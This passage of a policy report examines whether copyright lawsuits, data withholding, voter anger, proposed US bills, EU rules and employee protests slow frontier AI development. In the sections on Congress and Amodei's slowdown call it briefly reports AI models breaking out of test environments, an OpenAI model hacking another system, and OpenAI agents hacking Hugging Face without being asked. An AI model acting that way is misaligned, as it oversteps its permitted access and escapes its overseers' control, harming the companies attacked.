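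The losses were larger in a few areas, including medicine. The model that respected the blocks did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false statements written to fool AI. To test medical knowledge, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without blocked medical sites such as WebMD. Including those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science facts from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter version of the experiment, the biomedical score did not improve and the public health and science score rose by only 0.6 points.

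These models were far smaller than frontier models, which can memorize much more. On four-choice questions about New York Times articles, the small models scored between 27% and 29%, compared with 25% for guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had also written the questions, scored 91.7% without seeing the articles. Because small models can store so little of this knowledge to begin with, frontier models could lose more of it when creators withhold their work.

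The experiment also didn't test a shortage of text, because every model in the main comparison processed the same number of tokens. If creators withheld their work, a company that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would have to train on less or repeat some of it. Whitfill and colleagues' model gives a rough estimate of the delay. Training a model of the same size on 8% less text uses 8% less training compute, which would shorten its time horizon by about 4%. At the current pace, that is a delay of about six days. Losing half the text would cause a delay of about seven weeks. Both estimates assume that the missing text is of average value and that the company finds nothing to replace it.

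### The state of the lawsuits

By late May 2026, rights holders had filed 113 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States*, 2026). They filed another eight in November (Harfield, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, 2026).

Most of these cases depend on *fair use*, a rule that allows some copying without permission. American judges consider, among other things, whether the copier used the work for a new purpose and whether the copying hurts the market for the original.

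| Case | Decision on training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Authors v. Anthropic | Fair use, but building a library of pirated books was not | Settled |
| Authors v. Meta | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of harm | Trial planned on other issues as of July 2026 |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | Not fair use | Appeals court upheld this in September 2026 |
| New York Times, Authors Guild and others v. OpenAI and Microsoft | None yet | Both sides have asked for a ruling without a trial |
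| Music publishers v. Anthropic | None yet | Hearing in October 2026 |

The Meta decision is less favorable to AI companies than it looks. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) summarizes it as finding that training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because the plaintiffs' lawyers argued the case poorly. The judge worried that a model trained on books could flood the market with competing books. Complaints about slop could become legal evidence if authors can show that cheap AI books have reduced their sales.

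The Ross case is the first on AI training to reach a US appeals court. Ross had used summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing legal search engine. The court held that 2,243 of these summaries were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair use (Brinsa 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). But the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). A chatbot that answers questions about everything competes less directly with any one source than Ross did with Westlaw.

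The OpenAI case could matter more because it combines a dozen suits over books and news. Judge Sidney Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In the music publishers' case, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*), but remarks at a hearing don't reliably predict the final ruling.

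### The $1.5 billion settlement

In July 2026, a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over pirated books. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The authors' lawyer called it the largest known copyright recovery in history, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

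Anthropic can now easily afford the settlement. It equals about eight days of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

The settlement was a much larger burden when Anthropic agreed to it in late summer 2025. The growth rate in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) implies revenue of about $1.4 billion for that whole quarter, less than the settlement.

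A trial could have cost far more. US law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, or about $72 billion for 482,000 books. A court might not have awarded the maximum, but even a fraction could have ruined Anthropic in 2025. Lawsuits could therefore slow a leading company by taking its money, even if they didn't reduce its data.

### Whether a lawsuit has stopped a model

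No court appears to have ordered a leading AI company to withdraw a language model or stop a training run over copyright. NewsRadio 1000 KTOK's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has to destroy its pirated files. The company can keep its models.

Smaller companies have given up more. Ross closed its search engine in 2021, five years before it lost the appeal, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Udio, which makes a music generator, stopped letting users download their songs after it settled with Universal Music in October 2025. Its rival Suno settled with Warner Music a month later and promised to retire its existing models once it released licensed ones.

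Music companies can slow AI music generators by withholding recordings because three companies own most of the popular ones. A developer that cannot use their catalogs has few good alternatives, whereas a language model can learn the same fact from thousands of websites. Video may be similar to music. *AI copyright and training-data litigation wave*, a summary of legal news, says that lawsuits led ByteDance to pause its video project Seedance 2.0, though it gives no details.

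A ruling that a model itself contains illegal copies would be more dangerous to AI companies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) reports that a German court found song lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models" because the models could produce them. If other courts agreed, they could treat distributing a model much like distributing the lyrics. Companies would then have to remove the memorized text, block it in the model's answers or train a new model.

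### What companies can use instead

AI companies can buy permission to use creators' work. The digital rights group EFF, which thinks training is fair use, says developers are signing as many licenses as they can to avoid future lawsuits. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in the OpenAI case that these deals prove a working market for training data exists. Some websites use blocking to get paid, shutting out every popular AI crawler except that of a company they have a license with.

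Licenses work best when one seller owns a lot of material. Negotiating with millions of bloggers would cost more than most of their posts are worth. Books are easier to obtain because a company can buy and scan them. Anthropic did this with millions of printed books, and the judge in a lawsuit against the company ruled that it was lawful. Under that ruling, authors cannot keep a published book from a company willing to buy one copy.

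Models can also write training text, called *synthetic data*, for other models. Synthetic data can rephrase a good explanation in many ways or add worked solutions to a set of problems, but it cannot supply facts that no model has seen. If medical journals withheld the results of a new drug trial, a model could not recover them by writing more articles about the drug. Synthetic data can also make models worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models gradually lost rare information and eventually produced nonsense. Developers can mostly avoid this by keeping human text in the training data.

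Training on tasks that a computer can check needs even less human writing. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained on problems with automatically checked answers and no human-written solutions. Its score on a high school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. However, DeepSeek started with a model pretrained on ordinary human text, and this method helps much less with writing essays or songs.

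### Effects on capability, cost and who gets paid

Withholding work has probably had almost no effect on frontier AI capability so far. Novelists, illustrators and musicians have good reasons to withhold their work, but it matters least in programming and mathematics, where most of the recent acceleration occurred. Programmers and scientists own more useful material, but much of it is already public, and companies can create new programming problems themselves. Withholding could have more effect on AI's medical knowledge, and it has already changed which music products people can use.

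The effect on cost is larger but still modest for the leading companies. If Anthropic had to pay $3,000 for each of a million books every year, it would owe $3 billion a year, or about 4% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. If it cut its compute by the same percentage, it would fall less than three weeks behind. A startup with little revenue could not pay that much, so expensive data might protect the largest companies from new competitors.

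Creators have had the most success at getting paid. EFF suspects that the lawsuits are largely about gaining leverage in settlement talks, and the results so far fit that view. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors who will receive Anthropic's money consider it small compensation for the threat AI poses to their work. A ruling against OpenAI could considerably increase what AI companies have to pay creators. But to slow the best systems by much, courts would have to award damages large enough to reduce spending on compute, or order companies to stop using models they have already trained.

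## Whether public anger leads to laws that slow AI

Creators who sue AI companies mostly have to rely on laws written before modern AI existed, but angry voters can push for new ones. This pressure would slow AI only if politicians responded with binding laws and those laws held back research at the leading companies. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that lets the government delay or block frontier models, but the November midterms had made one much more likely.

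### How much AI mattered to voters

*Salience* is how much an issue sways people's votes. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast and then choose a candidate because of grocery prices. If most voters do this, a politician who ignores their views on AI loses few votes.

Even popular proposals often fail to become law. Political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes in US policy from 1981 to 2002. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. So although 64% of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, they may not get a law that slows it.

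Polls from the midterms seem to disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

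Both figures could be right, because a vote can have several major factors but only one main reason. The 1% is probably closer to the share of votes that AI decided. The 56% suggests that many more people considered AI, but the question combined it with data centers, so the answers can't show which of the two bothered them.

Commentators disagreed in the same way. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on exit polls like NBC's. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

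On those ballot measures, voters sided with opponents of data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. How much voters care about data centers compared with other issues hardly matters in such a vote, because they are deciding only that one issue. Public dislike can therefore become law directly where people vote on the question itself. But the United States has no national ballot measures, and these local ones covered data centers, not AI models.

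*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology stocks fell after the results because investors feared a slower data center buildout. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity, according to Hashim. "Affect" could mean delaying that growth by a few months, not necessarily losing it.

Candidates also treated data centers as an election issue. Democrats who took hard-line positions on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor ran ads attacking his Democratic opponent for wanting to make the state an AI data hub, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

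Politicians may attack AI companies because opinion is so one-sided. When Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Attacking AI companies wins a candidate more votes than it loses, though it may not win many. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek webinar after the election that voters felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done.

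### Incidents and anger

Anger alone had not produced a federal law before the election. Pew's measure of concern about AI had been roughly flat since 2023. In the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills passed House committees, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate bills would create a "kill switch" for AI and ban superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for voting on them.

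Washington's attitude had already begun to change, mostly for other reasons. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Until then, the White House had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. In July, members of the House proposed their own kill switch after an OpenAI model hacked another system (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

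The sponsors of newer bills give similar reasons. Representative Sara Jacobs complained that AI models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" and said that Americans were right to be worried (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It seems likely that public hostility makes such a bill politically safer to support, while incidents give politicians a reason to write it.

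Complaints about slop do little for these bills, which depend on people believing that AI is powerful.

### The three main bills

Three bills to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. That is a large change since September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden them. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

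| Bill | Sponsors | What the government could delay or block | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Models it finds dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | The release of any advanced model until it has approval | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | The release of models it finds too dangerous, and growth in capabilities or compute above a set rate | Government evaluators inside the companies |

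The SAFE AI Act could slow research the most. Under the act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, or how fast the company adds the inputs that produce them. The Center could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would slow growth by design. Suppose the office let a company's compute double each year instead of growing 2.5-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would be about 24% slower, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.8 months. After three years, the company would have about half as much compute as it would otherwise. The draft doesn't specify a growth rate, and the office might never use this power.

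Timing could weaken the law considerably. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. At the current pace, a time horizon of one work week would grow to 32 work weeks over those 18 months. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. If they are right, the rules on automated research would take effect after companies had automated it.

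Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027, expires, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act only on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The new Congress will therefore have to start again, with much larger Democratic majorities. The morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats could end up with 56 of the 100 senators and as many as 261 of the 435 representatives.

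Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats with 56 seats would have to persuade four Republicans. They would also need President Trump's signature, or at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override his veto. Hashim expects that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass tough safety standards and mandatory approval for the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign, because AI companies are already toning down their opposition and Trump hates losing, but he says nothing about the president is certain.

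Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin and colleagues point out that the Democrats who won in November were very different from one another and had little consensus on AI. A party can unite against data centers during a campaign and then split over whether to license models, ban some research or make companies pay for the damage their models cause.

State laws have advanced further but require less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety plans. California passed such a law in 2025, and a company can comply with it without delaying the training of its next model.

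### Lobbying, China and dependence on AI

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to prevent strict laws. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Campaign groups focused on AI spent much more during the 2026 elections. Gage counts $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that want AI to be safer or its companies less powerful, and only $27.9 million from groups that oppose strict rules.

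The industry's groups gained little from their spending. Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, lost the only competitive race it entered, according to Hashim. Two of the opposing groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. The Democratic wave might have produced many of these results without any AI money. Even so, members of Congress now have less reason to fear the industry's spending.

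Companies can also lobby for a weaker law. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Washington. The bill would let a judge block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The government would have to prove this danger to stop a release. The MONITOR Act would instead require companies to get approval before releasing a model, so uncertainty about a model would delay its release.

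Rivalry with China gives politicians another reason to hesitate over laws that slow AI. Leading the Future argues that regulation helps China and protects large companies from new competitors. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should keep the ability to halt AI development, but he agrees that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. He therefore thinks lasting restraint would require countries to check each other's compliance. An American law could slow development of the world's best systems for a while, since American companies build most of them, but the pressure to repeal it would grow as other countries caught up.

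Dependence on AI could make strict laws increasingly hard to pass. Barnett lists this dependence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and considers it hard to reverse. Part of it is economic. VandeHei and Allen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that US investment in AI will reach about $600 billion in 2026, or 2% of the economy. A law that sharply cut this investment could cause a recession, and voters care far more about their jobs and savings than about AI policy.

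### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured some effects of restrictions on technology, mostly in Europe. In late March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until April 28.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the ban affected programmers' output. They collected data on code published by more than 8,000 people in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They then compared the change in output in Italy with the change in the other countries. If the two groups' output would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference is the effect of the ban.

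Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, which probably explains some of the recovery.

The two economists later repeated the analysis with more than 36,000 people and found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. It is therefore unclear whether the ban made Italian programmers less productive overall. A ban today would probably hurt programmers' productivity much more, because they hand far larger tasks to AI than they did in 2023.

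The second study is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investments in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after that date. In an early version of their paper, they estimated that the law reduced the number of deals in the EU by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%, relative to the United States.

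These are large effects, but the data covered only the first few months of the law. Some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. The estimates would also include the effect of anything else that made American companies more attractive than European ones at the same time.

The Italian study measures how a ban on *using* AI affected programmers, and the GDPR study measures investment in young companies, almost none of which were training leading AI models. Neither measures frontier capability, so both results are consistent with frontier AI improving just as quickly as before. They are better evidence that laws can reduce adoption and discourage new companies.

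American limits on selling advanced chips to China come closer to showing that a law can slow a leading developer. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not a lack of money. DeepSeek still produced a very strong model within months, so it is unclear how much the ban slowed the company. The limits came from national security concerns and had little to do with public anger, but they restricted compute, which the Italian ban did not.

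### Delayed releases

European law has often delayed AI products. Google released its chatbot Bard in the US in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached most of the EU almost three months after its American release in December 2024. Apple's AI features took about five months to reach European iPhones, which Apple blamed on EU competition law. Meta's assistant took about 18 months to reach the EU, partly because the Irish regulator objected to Meta's plan to train on Europeans' public posts.

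In each case, the company had already built the product and could keep improving it while Europeans waited. The delays reduced adoption in Europe and probably cost the companies some revenue, but they did not require anyone to stop research.

The EU has had stronger powers under its AI Act since August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so public anger at chatbots can't explain its origin. According to CSIS, lawmakers rushed to add rules for models like ChatGPT after it came out. The Commission can now evaluate these models, order companies to reduce their risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

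A fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days of revenue. If a company paid the fine by cutting its compute by 3%, it would fall about 12 days behind, assuming its compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Losing the European market would cost much more. But the law does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could delay its European release and continue its research elsewhere.

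The US government has delayed a frontier model without a new law. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

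By July, the administration was deciding which organizations could use the newest models, according to a CNBC report cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The rules are unclear because the administration did not publish the voluntary testing framework it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In December, the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

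This review delayed customers' access, but OpenAI's own researchers could presumably keep using GPT-5.6. Once AI does much of a company's research, a rule on how the company uses a model internally could slow progress far more than a rule on releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before either internal use or release.

Barnett explains why even a ban on training runs above a certain amount of compute would be hard to maintain. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which makes it fairly easy to detect. But as algorithms improve, companies need less compute to reach the same capability. Barnett concludes that to hold back AI for more than a few months, a government would probably have to restrict some research as well.

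### How much a required wait would delay AI

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. It might seem that this would delay AI by two or three months, but the total depends on how often the wait applies and how much other work continues:

total delay = number of waits × length of each wait × (1 − speed during the wait)

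Speed here is a fraction of the normal speed. If all research on capabilities stops, the speed is zero and the company loses the whole wait. If its researchers keep working without any AI, it loses less. Lifland and colleagues estimate that progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, so researchers without AI would work at 1/1.7, or 59%, of the normal speed. Each 90-day wait would then delay the company by 37 days.

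Amodei's proposal would restrict the new model, so the company might still use the old one. If the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does, the company would work at 1/1.2, or 83%, of its potential speed without it, and a 90-day wait would set research back 15 days. The 20% is only an example, and a larger speedup would mean a longer setback.

The table shows the total delay to progress that would take one year without any waits. The range in each cell runs from the delay with 60-day waits to the delay with 90-day waits.

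| During the wait | One wait | Two waits | Four waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research on capabilities stops | 60–90 days | 120–180 days | 240–360 days |
| Research continues without AI | 25–37 days | 49–74 days | 99–148 days |
| Research continues with the older model | 10–15 days | 20–30 days | 40–60 days |

A single wait would delay progress once, but a wait for every new generation of models would lower the growth rate. With two 90-day waits and the older model still available, time horizons that double every 3.6 months would instead double every 3.9 months, or every 5.4 months if all research stopped during the waits.

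The number of waits depends on what counts as "much stronger". If the law defined it as a fixed step in capability, faster progress would trigger waits more often. If a company normally needed six months to take this step, and all research stopped for 90 days afterward, the waits would make progress take about 50% longer. If AI sped up research so that each step took three months, the waits would roughly double the time needed. The rule would therefore have a larger proportional effect when AI was improving faster. A company might avoid the waits by making many small improvements, unless the law compared each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

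Work outside the research group could make the delay shorter than the halt itself. In Gan's model, a 90-day halt at the start of an 18-month period would push back the end of that period by only about 34 days if companies kept adding chips. A company that normally tests a new model for a month before using it for research could also run those tests during the wait and lose only the rest of it.

How much the rule slowed progress at the frontier would depend on which companies had to wait. If it applied only to the company with the best model, a competitor a month behind could overtake that company during a 90-day halt, and the best available AI would keep improving. If it applied to every American company, Chinese companies could overtake them in the same way if they were close enough behind.

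### Whether rules can keep progress going

Some supporters of regulation argue that it helps AI in the long run. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that public alarm would lead to stricter rules, as it had with earlier technologies. It argued that distrust slows adoption and that companies need to be open about AI's limits to protect their own future. By this reasoning, an early rule that prevents a disaster could spare the industry a much harsher one later. LawAI, which studies law and AI, accepts that some safety rules hinder innovation but argues that others make AI much safer with little downside.

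Opponents worry more about the harm the rules themselves could do. According to CSIS, the federal government fought state AI laws because it feared they would discourage development. Rules can also take up researchers' time or keep out small companies that cannot afford to comply, as the fall in European venture deals suggests. And greater trust may not help AI companies much yet, since their revenue and user numbers have grown quickly while most of the public distrusted them.

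The case for early rules is stronger if their purpose is to prevent a disaster. After Chernobyl, reactor construction slowed even in countries where nothing had gone wrong, and a comparable AI disaster could lead governments to halt research for a year or more. A single 90-day wait with the older model still in use would delay AI by 15 days. On average, it would save as much time as it lost if it lowered the chance of a one-year halt by about four percentage points. Two 90-day waits that stopped all research would have to lower that chance by about 49 points, which is far less plausible.

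Nobody has measured how much any of these rules would reduce the chance of a disaster. People who care about safety may want AI to slow down anyway, and would then count the delay as a benefit.

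## Protests by employees, open letters and company decisions to slow down

The leaders of an AI company could choose to slow down without any new law. Employees, activists and other scientists have tried to persuade them to. This pressure has sometimes made a company drop a contract or a product, but it has done very little to slow research on the best systems.

### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018, news reports revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense use AI to analyze drone footage, under a program called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees, roughly one in 20, signed a petition demanding that Google withdraw, and several resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019 (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, 2026). Google also published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

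The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, which was little for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, took in about $137 billion that year. But some managers had hoped for much larger military contracts later, so the protest may have cost Google more than the value of this one.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work. By 2025, the military had raised the limit on Palantir's contract for a later version of Maven to about $1.3 billion.

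Google's pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. In 2022, the company won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025, it removed the ban on weapons from its principles, and two executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

Employees had less success against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Hundreds of workers signed letters and held demonstrations, but the contract prevents the companies from cutting off services because of a boycott. In 2024, Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices. Leaving Maven had been much easier because Google only had to let a small contract expire.

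The Maven protest changed which company did the military's work, but there is no sign that it slowed AI development. Something similar happened in February 2026, when Anthropic declined a deal with the Department of War and OpenAI made one.

### How often organizations stop or change a system

Pi and colleagues looked for patterns in 43 attempts to challenge AI systems, including the protests over Maven and Nimbus. They collected 87 candidates from an incident database, earlier studies and news reports, and kept only those in which identifiable people took action and made specific demands of an identifiable organization. Calling AI output slop on social media, for example, would not have qualified.

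Of the 43 challenges in the case table, 16 led an organization to abandon a system or plan, and five led to a technical repair. Six produced only symbolic change or no change. The rest are unresolved or ended in other ways, such as compensation or a new policy.

These numbers do not show that protests stop AI projects more often than they change them. Pi and colleagues took some of their cases from an earlier study of abandoned algorithms, which would inflate the number of abandonments. Some organizations also replaced what they abandoned. Arkansas, for example, dropped an algorithm that had sharply cut people's home care hours, then adopted another.

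None of the 16 abandoned projects was a frontier model. Seven belonged to public agencies, including an algorithm that lowered nearly 40% of A-level exam grades in Britain in 2020. The government dropped it within days because it could use teachers' grades instead. Pi and colleagues found that organizations tend to give in quickly when the harm is obvious and they have a cheap alternative. A company racing to build the best model has no such alternative.

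Two of the 43 campaigns demanded a pause in the development of advanced AI, and neither succeeded. One was an open letter in 2023. The other was a 30-day hunger strike in 2025 by the activist Guido Reichstadter, who wanted Anthropic to pause its work toward AGI. There were no reports that the company talked to him.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organizations abandon AI systems. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for entries where the description of the organization's response included words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", and found 143. They removed 52 of these, including some in which the organization had only updated the system or had later brought it back.

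The remaining 91 abandoned systems make up about 4% of the database. Outside feedback, often public backlash or criticism from experts, contributed to about half of the decisions to abandon them. About 85% of the systems were already in use, so most of the complaints came after the developers had finished their work.

A database of controversies naturally contains many systems that people complained about, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI. The respondents described 12 abandoned projects and most often blamed technical problems, followed by a lack of resources. They also described five projects they thought their organizations should have abandoned but had continued. The survey is very small, but it suggests that public pressure matters much less for projects the public has never seen, such as most frontier research, which companies do in private.

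### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, most of them early signers, and received contributions from 37. Almost none of the signers who contributed had much hope that the pause would happen when they signed. One signer, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

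Many people signed the open letter to draw attention to AI's risks. Some wanted to reach regulators or the public, and others wanted to make it easier for developers to be careful. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify caution. He thought they had probably slowed down a little, but acknowledged that nobody could know this.

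The labs' later actions offer little support for Reiner's guess. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he also criticized the letter for lacking technical detail. OpenAI was apparently following its own schedule. In May, Google said that it was training Gemini, a model it later presented as better than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

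The letter did not produce the pause it called for, but it drew attention, and Pi and colleagues credit it with encouraging discussion of regulation and safety standards during 2023. If those discussions lead to rules that slow AI development, the letter will have had an indirect effect.

Benjamin Kuipers, another signer, had explained why a pause was unlikely. The companies were competing intensely, and none could trust the others to stop.

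### The employee letter of July 2026

Three years later, on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies described the same problem in an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signers later rose to 1,171.

*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC11, said the letter urged the US government to slow AI development. The letter itself, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), made a narrower request. It asked the government to back work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Such tools might include a way to check whether a rival is secretly training a larger model. The signers wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

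The 2023 letter came largely from people outside the labs, whereas the new one was signed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Because some of the labs' bosses signed it, the request has more authority, but the letter is poor evidence that employees can force reluctant bosses to change course.

The signers worried that automated research could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. They did not mention public hostility or complaints about bad output in their statement. They had kept their jobs and were asking for a way to slow everyone down together, whereas Geoffrey Miller had predicted that moral disgust would drive researchers out of AI. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

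### Amodei's calls for a slowdown

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for an AI slowdown on September 12, days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons, neither of which was public hostility. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that more capable agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

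Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. Today's models show many of the problems researchers need to solve. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

His plan had three parts. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic promised to do only the first on its own. Outside access could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but the promise did not delay any model.

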